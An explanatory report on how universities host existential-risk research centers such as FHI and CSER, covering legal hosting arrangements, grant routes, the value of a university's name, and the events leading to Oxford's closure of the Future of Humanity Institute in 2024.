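# Universities as hosts for existential-risk research centers

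## What are existential-risk research centers, and what does it mean for a university to host one?

An existential-risk research center is an organization whose staff study how humanity might go extinct, or permanently lose most of its potential, and what could prevent either. They typically work on engineered pandemics, nuclear war, environmental damage and advanced artificial intelligence. Several of the best-known centers developed within universities, which employed the researchers and held the centers' funds.

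The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the oldest case discussed here, at Oxford in 2005 as a three-year project. Oxford closed it in April 2024. At its peak it had around 40 staff, according to its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, by its longtime researcher Anders Sandberg (2024). At Cambridge, the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012. Its first postdoctoral researchers started only in September 2015, and its *About us* page gives a full-time team of fourteen. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which ran at Oxford from 2018 to July 2025, studied how people who want to do the most good should choose what to work on. Existential risk was one topic among several for its philosophers, economists and psychologists.

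Other groups are independent research institutes, which are their own legal entities and belong to no university. The Centre for the Governance of AI began as a team within FHI and left Oxford in 2021. ALLFED, a nonprofit whose board included Sandberg, works on how to feed people during disasters such as a nuclear winter.

### Why the research is speculative

Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", as quoted on the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* page. Extinction alone would make a poor definition, because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down. The philosopher Hilary Greaves makes this point in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* and concludes that the catastrophe is dying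 out early. The half of the definition about lost potential covers futures in which people survive but can never recover, and the usual example is permanent global totalitarianism.

Researchers have very little data for estimating how likely an existential catastrophe is. Insurers can estimate the risk of house fires from past fires, but an existential catastrophe "has never happened in all of human history", as Bostrom told the journal *Global Policy*, and nobody can run an experiment to find out how likely one is.

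Calculation from theory runs into a different difficulty, which Sandberg worked out with Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand for the fear that particle accelerators might produce something that destroys the planet. Suppose physicists calculate the chance of such a disaster at one in a billion, and suppose that one calculation of this kind in a thousand contains a serious mistake. (Both numbers are invented for illustration.) Write $X$ for the disaster and $A$ for the calculation being sound. Then

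$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A).$$

The first term is about $10^{-9}$. The second is $10^{-3}$ times the chance of disaster if the calculation is wrong, and nobody knows that chance. The second term is larger than the first if the chance exceeds one in a million. So the careful calculation settles much less than it seems to, and the researcher still has to judge how often experts make mistakes.

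Researchers also dispute the methods. Sandberg, Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković argued in 2010 that the historical record misleads us about some catastrophes, because no one would be alive to observe a history in which the worst had occurred. They called this bias the "anthropic shadow", and Sandberg counts it among FHI's notable results. In 2024 the Global Priorities Institute published a working paper titled *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. Two institutes at the same university could therefore disagree about whether a basic correction to the data was needed.

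The subject also has no home discipline, a department whose members would agree on what counts as good work in it. FHI mixed philosophers with computer scientists, mathematicians and economists. Sandberg observes that academic funders like research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a disciplinary home, and FHI began with none of these. Bostrom liked to illustrate the subject's neglect with a database search that returned 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. The count is old and probably exaggerates the neglect, because a specialist on nuclear war or pandemics may never use the phrase "human extinction". *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the critical book *Calamity Theory*, cites the comparison from a 2013 essay of Bostrom's but has a more basic objection to the field. Drawing on Hannah Arendt, it treats the dangers people pose to one another as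 a permanent political condition, and it regards attempts to "solve" existential risk once and for all as dangerous in themselves. Someone who accepts this argument would doubt that the field is a science that only lacks better data.

Universities judge research largely through disciplines, and much of what these centers do has low academic legibility, meaning that established disciplines can't easily recognize and judge it. Sandberg recalls that in FHI's early years its members felt strongly constrained to write academically legible papers, and that the outside faculty on its appointment panels had to be able to follow a candidate's work.

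### What a host is

In this report, a host is the institution that legally employs a center's staff, holds its money and is responsible for its conduct. A hosted center is usually a legal part of the university, even if its own director, logo and website make it look like a separate organization.

Under the *Centres and Institutes Procedure* (2022) of the University of New South Wales in Sydney, an internal center has no legal status separate from the university. It cannot employ anyone, buy or sell assets, or enter a contract in its own name. The procedure also requires each center to have its own cost code and set of accounts, and to register its name as a business name, which is perhaps why outsiders take such bodies for separate organizations. But the accounts are part of the university's books, and the business name refers to the university itself. The University of Melbourne likewise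 does not normally incorporate its institutional centers.

These are Australian rules. Details differ elsewhere, but the English arrangements are much the same. The University of Cambridge is a single corporation, legally named "The Chancellor, Masters, and Scholars of the University of Cambridge". A research contract for CSER is therefore a contract with that corporation, and the university's financial regulations require the head of its Research Operations Office to approve and sign it. At the University of Oxford, four officers hold authority over research contracts: the Vice-Chancellor, the Registrar, the Chief Financial Officer and the Executive Director of Research Services. They may delegate it, so a center's director could in principle receive the power to sign, but does not get it simply by running the center. Under the University of Oxford's *Contract management guidelines*, even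 someone who manages a budget may not commit the department to a contract without a separate delegation.

A research center is usually an internal unit that answers to a larger body within the university. The University of Auckland's *Research Centres Policy* requires every research center to have a primary host, either a faculty or a large-scale research institute. FHI was an institute within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy and answered to it. CSER is part of an umbrella institute that houses several centers and sits outside any one discipline. Exceptions include subsidiary companies owned by universities and collaborative centers with outside partners, which at Melbourne have their own boards of management. Hybrid arrangements split a center's work between a university and a separate nonprofit.

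A university that creates a center can also close it. UNSW approves a center for three, five or seven years at a time, and a deputy vice-chancellor may close it after the review at the end of that period. The deputy vice-chancellor may also close it earlier if a dean or steering-committee chair recommends it because the center is no longer financially viable or no longer fits the university's strategy, if the center has seriously broken university policy, if it is likely to bring the university into disrepute, or if a larger center supersedes it. A center could therefore lose its host even if its research is good, for example because the university's strategy has changed.

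Heads of department have a reason to control an adventurous center's hiring, because its losses could come out of their colleagues' money. Cambridge departments bear all costs and losses from contracts that they enter or that others enter for them. Under Imperial College London's *Financial Regulations* (2024), departmental funds cover overspending on research projects.

### One grant, by two routes

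Suppose a foundation offers £300,000 to pay one researcher to study engineered pandemics for three years. The figures are again made up, but the steps are typical.

At a university, the department first works out what the project will cost. Imperial, for instance, uses full economic costing, which counts every resource the work will consume, including the building and the administrators. The university uses this costing to set overhead, the share of a grant it takes for such indirect costs. If it takes 20 percent of a three-year, £300,000 grant, £60,000 goes to the university and £240,000 remains, or £80,000 a year for the researcher's salary, the employer's contributions and some travel. If the money is a private gift, the university also does due diligence, which means checking the donor and the source of the money before accepting it. The research office, not the center, then signs the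 agreement with the foundation.

The money next goes into a university account. Oxford's financial rules apply to all funds that university bodies receive or hold "from whatever source", including private gifts, under the University of Oxford's *Council Regulations 1 of 2010* (2010). Even after the university approves a grant, the center may have to wait for the money. Sandberg reports that one small grant took 308 emails to reach FHI's account within the Philosophy Faculty after both the funder and the university had approved it. This is a single grant, and the count comes from the side that was annoyed, so we can't infer from it what was normal.

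The center can fill the post only at this point, and the university employs the new researcher. The university continues to supervise spending afterwards. Imperial College London's *Post Award Management Policy* requires each expense to fit the budget, the funder's terms and the project's dates, and the lead researcher is accountable for it to the head of department.

If the same £300,000 goes to an independent institute, the foundation signs the agreement with the institute itself and pays the money into the institute's own bank account. The director then chooses a researcher and signs the employment contract, within any limits the board has set but without going through a faculty. The institute still has to cover indirect costs, including rent, payroll, insurance, accountants and legal advice, and a small one may pay more for them than the £60,000 the university took. It also has no larger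 body to support it if the project overspends or the next grant doesn't come.

By either route, the salary is soft money, meaning time-limited grants and gifts rather than permanent university funding. The job ends after three years unless someone has found another grant. Being based at a university does not by itself change this. The University of Essex's *Policy and Procedures for Approving and Monitoring Research Institutes and Centres* (2022) distinguishes externally funded centers, which have to satisfy their funders, from those in which the university invests its own money. Existential-risk centers have relied heavily on outside funders. Since firing anyone at Oxford was "basically impossible", in Sandberg's words, FHI used contracts of two or three years to take chances on unusual people, and it offered an extension to perhaps 30 percent of them.

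Funding also differs in how it can be spent. A restricted gift is a donation that the recipient may spend only on the purpose agreed with the donor. A grant for pandemic research, for example, cannot pay for a philosopher of AI. Gifts without such a condition are worth more to a center whose priorities change often. Even an "unrestricted" gift to a hosted center, however, is legally a gift to the university for that center's use, because the center is not a separate legal entity.

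### Independent of whom?

People who debate whether these centers should leave universities often say that a center needs "independence", which can mean different things. Intellectual independence is the freedom to choose questions and publish the answers. Administrative independence is the power to hire, sign contracts and spend money without someone else's permission. Financial independence is the ability to continue if a particular funder withdraws.

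FHI's history shows how much these can differ. In its first years it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom and little unrestricted money, so it sought academic grants and did work that its members thought less important "just to pay the bills". Lack of money was the main limit on its intellectual independence at that point. Between 2005 and 2016, 60 percent of its funding came through the Oxford Martin School, an interdisciplinary Oxford body started with James Martin's money, 20 percent from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20 percent from private donors. The Amlin money paid for work on systemic risk in insurance, which Sandberg calls useful but "not a natural fit".

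Then Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Sandberg says this funding was unrestricted and let FHI expand its research as it thought best. But a large part of the 2018 grant went unspent, which he attributes to the Faculty's limited capacity to process hires and its later hiring freezes. Sandberg warns that his account is not unbiased, and the Faculty may well have seen its own workload differently. Still, by his account, FHI had nearly all the intellectual freedom it wanted and was rich by the standards of a philosophy department, but could not use much of the money to hire researchers. It had also come to depend on Open Philanthropy more than on any other funder.

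According to Sandberg, the Centre for the Governance of AI left Oxford to escape the Faculty's administrative restrictions. Leaving allowed it to sign its own contracts but did not in itself make the team less dependent on its funders. An independent institute that relies on one large donor may be less free to offend that donor than a tenured professor is to offend a dean.

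## What does a university give a center?

When the Centre for the Governance of AI left Oxford, it gave up several things that a small nonprofit has trouble providing for itself. A university can award degrees, sponsor visas and compete for public research money, and it employs experts in most fields. It also lets a center use its name. The benefit of the name is the hardest to assess, because the people who use it are often impressive anyway.

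### Students and doctoral supervision

A university can award doctorates, while an independent institute can train people through internships and fellowships but normally can't give them a doctorate. In 2018 FHI began to fund Oxford doctoral (DPhil) students whose work was close to its own. Sandberg says they came from nearly every academic division of the university, including law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology. The students took their degrees in their own subjects, so an institute inside a philosophy faculty could have a zoologist thinking about its questions for several years without the faculty having to appoint one.

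FHI's Research Scholars Programme, which began in the same year, depended much less on the university. It paid promising young researchers to spend two years at the institute and did not lead to a degree, so an independent institute could run something similar.

CSER helped create a degree in its own subject, the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, a one-year taught master's course. CSER announced that applications would open in September 2024 for an October 2025 intake, and the University of Cambridge is now taking applications for October 2027. The course covers what drives global risks, how to study unprecedented events, and how policymaking works in practice. It's meant for future researchers and for people who will work in government or industry. Graduates can apply to continue to a PhD, and Cambridge offers one in Global Risk and Resilience, which takes three to four years full-time.

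A university can offer a recognized degree in a subject that has no home discipline. Employers and other universities know roughly what a Cambridge master's degree is worth, even if they have never heard of existential risk. MPhil applicants can also ask to be considered for a Gates Cambridge Scholarship, which the center doesn't have to raise money for. But teaching takes time away from research. Each MPhil student gets ten hours of individual supervision, six of them for the dissertation, so a hypothetical class of twenty would need 200 hours a year, plus time for lectures and marking. The first class should have finished only in 2026, which is too recent to know what its graduates will do.

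### Colleagues in other fields

FHI shared offices with the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics in its first years, and the Oxford Martin School put it in touch with institutes working on more specific problems. One result was a program on the impacts of future technology, which began in 2011. The economist Carl Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne used the program to develop a way to estimate which jobs machines could take over. Their estimate that 47 percent of jobs were at risk is widely cited but, according to Sandberg, also widely misunderstood.

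Neighboring research groups can also take over work that a center wants to stop doing. The work on automation continued in other Oxford Martin programs, and FHI passed its research on insurance to a collaboration with the Institute for New Economic Thinking at Oxford. At Cambridge, CSER is one of three centers in the Institute for Technology and Humanity. The other two study artificial intelligence, so CSER researchers can ask colleagues there when they need to understand an AI system.

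Still, some of the people a center needs work outside its university. FHI had to win over AI researchers who doubted that AI safety was a real science, many of whom worked elsewhere. FHI's members did this by publishing at AI conferences, which an independent institute can do too.

### Employment, visas and public grants

British employers need a Home Office sponsor license to hire most skilled workers from abroad. A university already has one, along with staff who know the procedure, while a new nonprofit has to apply for its own or hire only people who can already work in the country. Because the field has few specialists anywhere, that restriction could rule out the best candidate.

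A university post probably also looks safer to a young researcher who hopes for an academic career, because other universities recognize it. The job can still be insecure. For example, CSER (2025) advertised a research assistant post at three days a week on a twelve-month contract, with a salary of £32,546 to £35,116.

Universities also make it easier to get public research grants. FHI's first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was part of ENHANCE, an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement. Later the European Research Council, the EU's main funder of basic research, awarded €2 million for a project on making decisions under radical uncertainty. Its aim was to find something better than the precautionary principle, the rule that one should avoid actions that might cause serious harm, even without proof that they will.

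The European Research Council accepts research organizations other than universities as hosts, and Britain's research councils fund independent institutes that have qualified for recognition. But qualifying takes work that a university has already done. Public money also comes with the approval of expert reviewers, which gives some credibility to a field that others suspect of being science fiction.

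Sandberg's breakdown of FHI's income up to 2016 leaves out public grants, so their financial importance is hard to judge. The European Research Council grant was much smaller than Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million and, like FHI's early academic grants, was tied to a project.

### What is the name worth?

CSER's founders were open about wanting to use Cambridge's prestige. According to CSER, they aimed to steer a small part of the university's intellectual resources, and of "the reputation built on its past and present scientific pre-eminence", toward ensuring humanity's survival. Bostrom saw a similar benefit in Oxford, writing in a 2018 poem that "our unusual proclivities are shielded from ridicule" there.

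Researchers can test whether a prestigious affiliation changes how people judge a piece of work by hiding the affiliation from some of the judges. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes such an experiment with 500 papers submitted to a computer science conference. The experimenters randomly divided the reviewers into two groups, only one of which could see the authors' names and institutions. Nearly every paper went to two reviewers from each group. The experimenters used the blind reviewers' ratings as a measure of each paper's quality, then checked whether the other reviewers judged prestigious authors more favorably than that quality would predict.

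Leaving out the factors that made no detectable difference, their model is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -1.83 + 0.80\,q + 0.46\,u + 0.49\,f + 0.74\,c,$$

where $p$ is the chance that a reviewer who can see the authors recommends acceptance and $q$ is the paper's quality in standard deviations from the average. The other three variables are 1 or 0. They record whether the paper has an author from one of the world's top 50 universities for computer science ($u$), a famous author ($f$), or an author from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook ($c$).

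Affiliation with a top university multiplies the odds of a favorable review by 1.58 ($e^{0.46}$). For an average paper with no other advantage, this raises the chance from about 14 percent to about 20 percent. The paper would have to be 0.57 standard deviations better to get the same increase on merit alone.

The experiment has weaknesses. Reviewers bid for the papers they wanted, and those who could see the authors tended to favor top universities and companies, so the two groups of reviewers may have differed in more than whether they could see the authors. It also ended before final acceptance decisions, and *The role of author identities in peer review* points to published concerns about the experiment's methods.

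The advantage came from prestige, not from being at a university. A famous author multiplied the odds by 1.63, and an author from a top company by 2.10. Papers whose authors were mostly academics, at any university, had odds only 1.07 times those of other papers, a difference the experimenters could not distinguish from no effect. On these numbers, a center would gain from being at Oxford but perhaps not from being at an obscure university, and an independent institute that became famous might not need a university.

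Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) found a much smaller effect in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*. They asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate an abstract on a scale from 4 to 20, and varied only the author's country and university. Any plausible average effect was smaller than 0.3 points. However, the participants had nothing at stake and had been told to read the abstract. Nielsen and colleagues point out that scientists may ignore work from less reputable places without reading it, which their experiment could not detect. An official who receives forty reports also has to decide which ones to read.

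### Do officials care?

The political scientist Carey Doberstein tested whether the stated source of research affects how credible government policy analysts find it. He gave analysts in British Columbia excerpts from research on the minimum wage and income tax, and switched the stated source for half of the analysts. In *Do Think Tanks Matter?*, his account of the experiment in Public Health Post, he reports that attributing an excerpt by the Fraser Institute, a right-leaning think tank, to University of Toronto academics raised the odds of a higher credibility rating by nearly 300 percent. Attributing work by Toronto economists to a left-leaning think tank lowered the odds by 68 percent. *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (Doberstein 2016) reports a larger version of the experiment, with 701 analysts in four provinces, and again finds a "credibility bonus" for academics.

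This is closer to the situation of an existential-risk center, but the comparison probably overstates the advantage of being at a university. The analysts were reading about taxes and wages, and may have known which side each think tank would take. A nonprofit that studies pandemics doesn't have the same political reputation. It might still look like an advocacy group, since it exists to reduce the risks it studies, and Doberstein found that analysts trusted advocacy groups least. The contrast was less stark in *Evaluating use of evidence in US state governments*, where civil servants in three states preferred programs supported by evidence from university teams, but also favored evidence from independent teams within government.

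Officials can believe a source and still not be influenced by it. *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) showed 1,713 people in American local government pairs of imaginary programs and asked which they would recommend. They were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a program with a large effect than one with no effect, and 8.9 points more likely to recommend one with favorable politics than one with unfavorable politics. Evidence from a randomized experiment, usually the most trustworthy kind, added only 2.2 points over evidence from a focus group, a difference that could have been due to chance. The study did not vary who had done the research, and only 0.7 percent of the people emailed took part. Still, existential-risk researchers have so little data that they can rarely report a measured effect, which is what persuaded these officials most, and a university's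 respected name may not make up for that.

A university's name also helps a center less if people stop trusting universities. In June 2026, 38 percent of American adults had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in higher education, down from 42 percent in 2025 and 57 percent in 2015, according to Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Higher Education Slips Back Slightly*. Half of Democrats but only 23 percent of Republicans were confident, so a university affiliation could help a researcher more with Democrats than with Republicans. Among people who lacked confidence, 31 percent mentioned political agendas on campus and 30 percent mentioned cost.

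British people still hold scientists in high esteem but see universities less favorably, according to a survey of 4,173 people reported in Times Higher Education's *Distrust in institutions doesn’t extend to science or universities* (2026). Much of their discontent is about whether degrees are worth the money. Ipsos' *Great Britain least likely of 31 countries to see university degrees* (2026) found that Britons were the least likely of 31 nationalities to think a degree important for success in life. Someone can doubt the value of a degree and still trust an Oxford virologist. These polls are also about universities in general, and I expect civil servants to think better of Oxford and Cambridge than of the sector as a whole.

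### How much of the access came from the university?

FHI's staff reached officials. Sandberg names eight who were invited to present to the UK parliament, including Bostrom, Toby Ord and Allan Dafoe, who led the AI governance team. The United Nations invited Bostrom to address its 70th General Assembly in 2015 on international security and AI. Dafoe spoke to the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence, and Ord advised the UN Secretary-General's office. Several junior researchers worked in government on secondment.

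Oxford's Martin School asked its institutes how their research could change the world, and supported policy outreach by those that had an answer. Oxford's name also helped with the press. Two of the tabloid headlines that Sandberg reprints credit an "Oxford boffin" and an "Oxford prof", and neither mentions FHI.

Oxford's name alone was not enough to expand FHI's policy work. FHI had the name from 2005, but Sandberg says its policy work grew in the years just before the pandemic. By then Bostrom had published *Superintelligence*, his 2014 bestseller on the dangers of advanced AI, the staff had grown, and governments had become more interested in the subject. COVID-19 then made governments far more aware of global risks. Sandberg also says that FHI never had trouble interesting the public, because people were naturally drawn to its topics, and that its members often worried about getting too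 much media attention.

CSER's history suggests that individuals matter a great deal. The center says that workshops it helped organize at the Vatican contributed to the Pope's encyclical on climate change, which came out in June 2015, three months before CSER's first postdoctoral researchers started work. The center had hardly any research staff at the time, but it had Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a member of the Vatican's academy of sciences.

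Rees and Huw Price were Cambridge professors, so they could help found a center there without giving up their positions. A university may therefore do as much for a center's access by supplying well-connected people as by impressing officials with its name.

The Centre for the Governance of AI is the closest thing to a test of what a university gives a center, because the team left Oxford and kept working on the same subject. Sandberg says it went on to "great success" as an independent organization. But the team had already spent four years at Oxford, and its members kept the reputations they had made there. Their success therefore doesn't show how a group of unknown researchers would have done without a university from the start.

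## Why did Oxford close the Future of Humanity Institute?

The Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from hiring and fundraising in 2020. The governance team left Oxford the next year, while the rest of FHI stayed. FHI's former staff mostly blame the faculty for the institute's closure in 2024, although some put much of the blame on FHI itself.

Nearly all the testimony comes from FHI's side. Oxford has issued only brief statements, so any account of the faculty's reasons has to rely largely on what FHI's staff say about them. Sandberg, who wrote the final report, worked at FHI from 2006 until it closed. The fullest account, *The Misfit Prodigy* by the journalist Tom Ough (2025), is based mainly on interviews with former staff. The faculty's chair declined to comment to Ough, and the university answered his detailed questions with the statement it had already issued when FHI closed. The magazine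 Asterisk, which ran a shorter version as Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, receives money from Coefficient Giving, which had been FHI's largest funder.

### A three-year project that kept growing

In 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. Bostrom, who was a postdoctoral fellow in the Faculty of Philosophy, heard from another philosopher, Julian Savulescu, that Martin wanted to fund research on the future, and he made his case to the university's development office. According to FHI legend, Oxford seated the two men together at a dinner for donors and Bostrom won Martin over. Ough treats the story with caution, since Martin died in 2013 and Bostrom no longer remembers which dinner happened when.

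A small part of the gift paid for a few researchers for three years. Bostrom already belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, and FHI became part of it. The choice of faculty may not have seemed very important in 2005, when no one was planning for forty people from a dozen fields.

FHI's income stayed modest for a decade. By Sandberg's figures, the Oxford Martin School provided £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and another £1.2 million by 2014. Amlin paid £0.9 million for the insurance research, and private donors gave £760,000 before 2016. Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant of £13.3 million was about three times the total from these sources, about £4.2 million, and came from what was then the largest donation in the faculty's history.

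FHI's programs for young researchers began in the same year, and researchers could now set up their own teams within the institute, with wide autonomy. Just before the pandemic, the 40 or so staff were putting desks wherever they could find room.

The way they ran the institute changed much less. Bostrom tried to protect his researchers from the ordinary demands of academic life, so they didn't have to teach and had very few planning meetings. Sandberg thinks an informal structure like this cannot survive beyond a certain size and that FHI "somewhat failed" to replace it. Much of the administration depended on a few people who worked very long hours. Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations jobs, sometimes worked 22 hours in a day.

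Most of FHI's new staff weren't philosophers, but the institute still belonged administratively to the Faculty of Philosophy. In a statement to The Guardian, quoted by the Oxford Times, Bostrom said that FHI began to face "a pressure to conform", and he called what followed "death by bureaucracy".

### The freeze

According to FHI's closing statement, the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020. Ough says the university imposed the freeze late that year. Both may be right, since FHI was part of the faculty and the faculty was part of the university, but it's unclear who made the decision. Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the freeze and the other new restrictions were meant to throttle FHI's work.

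A former employee says that the hiring freeze applied specifically to FHI and was not part of a general policy, although many universities stopped hiring in 2020 because of the pandemic. The Global Priorities Institute, which belonged to the same faculty and shared some of FHI's funders, kept recruiting.

The faculty sometimes agreed to lift the freeze temporarily, but not for long enough to restore FHI's numbers. By the time Singh left in June 2022, FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size. The faculty replaced her with an administrator who covered only a fraction of her hours. FHI also lost the ability to update its own website that year.

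A hiring freeze does more damage to an institute that relies on short contracts, as FHI did, than to an ordinary department. Suppose all 40 staff were on their first three-year contracts when the freeze began, and FHI extended its usual 30 percent. Three years later, about 12 people would be left. This is only a rough illustration, since some senior researchers had been there for over a decade and exceptions to the freeze let in a few new people. But the faculty could make FHI lose most of its staff without dismissing anyone, just by stopping it from replacing those who left.

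Money was not the main problem by this stage. Most research centers that rely on grants worry that the money will run out before the work is done, but FHI still had much of its 2018 grant unspent.

### Attempts to save it

Senior staff considered several solutions. Bostrom could have remained in charge of research and handed management to a chief executive. FHI could have joined one of Oxford's colleges, which largely govern themselves, or left the university altogether. It also discussed moving to the Faculty of Physics.

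None of this happened. Ough reports that staff were reluctant to give up their connection with Oxford. They suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the transfer to physics, but he gives no evidence beyond their suspicion. A physics faculty might also have had doubts about taking on an institute full of philosophers, biologists and AI researchers that another faculty was struggling to administer.

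If FHI had left the university, it would have given up the Oxford name. It also could not have taken its unspent money without the university's agreement, because the money legally belonged to Oxford.

FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor, the head of the university, to give the institute more autonomy. Former staff told Ough that Oxford did not take this well. Any university would dislike a donor asking its leader to intervene in how a faculty supervises an institute, and the faculty could easily have seen the request as an attempt to bypass it.

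### The 1996 email

In 1996, when he was 23, Bostrom posted to a mailing list for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to radically improve human bodies and lengthen lives. The discussion was about offensive ways of putting things. As an example, he wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people and that he believed this. He then used a racial slur to illustrate how most people would hear such a remark. By his own account, he apologized within 24 hours.

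In January 2023 Bostrom learned that the writer Émile P. Torres was likely to publish the email. Torres once supported and now criticizes longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Bostrom published the email himself, with an apology that repudiated it and called it disgusting. He also wrote that he was not an expert on whether genes contribute to differences between groups in cognitive ability. Critics complained that this left the question open, and some FHI staff also disapproved of the apology.

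The university condemned the views in the email "in the strongest terms possible" and suspended Bostrom while it investigated, barring him from contacting his colleagues or working for FHI. His staff asked what would happen to the institute, and Ough heard that the university refused to discuss this because it was a matter for the director. In August 2023 the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, and he returned to his duties.

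The email was FHI's worst public embarrassment, but not its only one. In 2022, FHI staff were among the many people who traveled to the Bahamas, where the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was planning a huge program of longtermist philanthropy. His business collapsed that autumn and turned out to have defrauded its customers. Elon Musk had also given FHI money, and The Guardian called Bostrom an "Elon Musk-backed philosopher" in its headline about the closure.

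A center can therefore expose its host to scandal over matters that have little to do with its research, such as a director's old emails or a donor's later behavior. The center is also vulnerable to its host's decisions. Because FHI was legally part of Oxford, the university could cut the institute off from its director for months while it investigated him.

### The closure

In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts of the remaining staff. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, told Ough that he learned of the closure in March 2024, when a university IT worker came to his desk and said that FHI was closing and he would have to return his computer. Oxford closed the institute on 16 April.

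In its statement, the university says that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and decided to close FHI "after such consideration". It also recognizes the institute's "important contribution" to an emerging field. It does not mention the freeze, the email or any failing by FHI.

Bostrom told Ough that Oxford had given him a more specific reason, a lack of "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. He says he also asked whether the email had anything to do with the decision and was told it did not. Oxford has not contradicted his account of either conversation.

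### Was the faculty to blame?

Former staff who blame the faculty say it was too slow and rigid for the kind of work FHI did. They cite the small grant that needed 308 emails and a COVID-19 forecasting project that FHI could not expand because the university would have found the grant for it too difficult to administer. Multiple staff told Ough that relations got worse when a new faculty chair, Chris Timpson, arrived in 2018.

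Bostrom attributes the trouble to "a very different cultural mindset". As he describes it, a philosophy faculty hires someone to teach ancient philosophy and, when that person retires 40 years later, hires a replacement to teach the same subject, while FHI wanted to work on whatever seemed most important at the time. This is a caricature, though a faculty that has to teach the same subjects every year has good reasons to hire slowly. Hiring mistakes also last longer there, because a permanent lecturer has no two-year contract that can be left to expire, as FHI's could.

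A few people suspect worse motives. One former FHI member wondered whether its success had made others at Oxford jealous, and a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit in the same building, thought someone must have a personal grudge. Ough reports no evidence for either theory.

FHI's staff often dealt with the faculty's delays, so there is little reason to doubt that the delays were real. Staff are less reliable on the faculty's motives, because a hiring freeze meant to destroy the institute could look the same to them as one meant to make it sort out its administration.

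### Was FHI to blame?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the usual story is one-sided. He joined FHI as an administrator in 2011 and later became CSER's first executive director. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that Ough quotes, he wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

When Ó hÉigeartaigh arrived, people at FHI regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who blocked everything they wanted to do. Ó hÉigeartaigh went to see him, and the two began meeting monthly to work out how FHI could do what it was planning. Nearly all of it turned out to be possible, though FHI sometimes had to follow a process it had been ignoring or tell someone who needed to know. Skipping these steps had caused the administrator a great deal of extra work. Afterwards he regularly worked overtime to help FHI meet its deadlines, and once he worked on Easter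 Monday to sort out a visa problem for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

This is the closest thing available to a before-and-after comparison. The faculty and its rules stayed the same when the meetings began, yet FHI then found it much easier to get things done. But the evidence is limited, because FHI was much smaller in 2011 and Ó hÉigeartaigh is describing his own success. He also expects that relations later became too bad for such meetings to work. Another former administrator, who spent three and a half years at FHI, has publicly disagreed about how to divide the blame.

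Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks Bostrom's stubbornness helped protect FHI's freedom to choose its own questions. But he complains that Bostrom was just as stubborn about fonts, expensive cups and administrative processes, where FHI would have lost almost nothing by cooperating. These quarrels used up goodwill that FHI needed for more important disagreements with Oxford.

The university also reproved FHI staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for traveling without risk assessments. Ough heard that FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty kept paying the monthly charges. The university had reasons to care about such small matters, though someone working on human extinction might naturally find them ridiculous. It may have to produce staff emails in response to a legal request, and its insurer may want to know that it assessed the risks of a trip. If FHI didn't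 do the paperwork, someone in the faculty had to do it.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, the mathematician who led the Research Scholars Programme, made a related criticism when he resigned in August 2021. In his letter, which he showed to Ough, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who put little effort into communicating with staff. Cotton-Barratt thought Bostrom had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university and that this had harmed the institute.

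Cotton-Barratt had shared the letter with FHI staff and some of the institute's allies, and someone passed it on to the faculty. Bostrom told Ough that the letter was well-meant but "set us back administratively by about a year". If so, the faculty was probably still open to persuasion in 2021, and it learned from the letter that one of FHI's own senior people agreed with its complaints.

Sandberg concedes much of this. In the "Where we failed" section of his report, he writes that FHI did not invest enough in university politics to build a stable relationship with the faculty. He also says it made serious missteps in its messages to other parts of the university because it misjudged how people would take them. Because Sandberg was one of FHI's most loyal members, these admissions are more convincing than his complaints about the faculty.

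### Did the two sides value different work?

Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, thinks the faculty wanted well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI wanted "cool ideas that could improve the world". A don from another department told Ough that the philosophers didn't seem to think much of the institute.

The difference was probably smaller at the start, when FHI depended on academic grants and published 40 journal papers in under two years. Open Philanthropy's money came with fewer obligations, so FHI no longer had to produce the kind of work the faculty could recognize. This also gave the philosophers less reason to put up with the institute.

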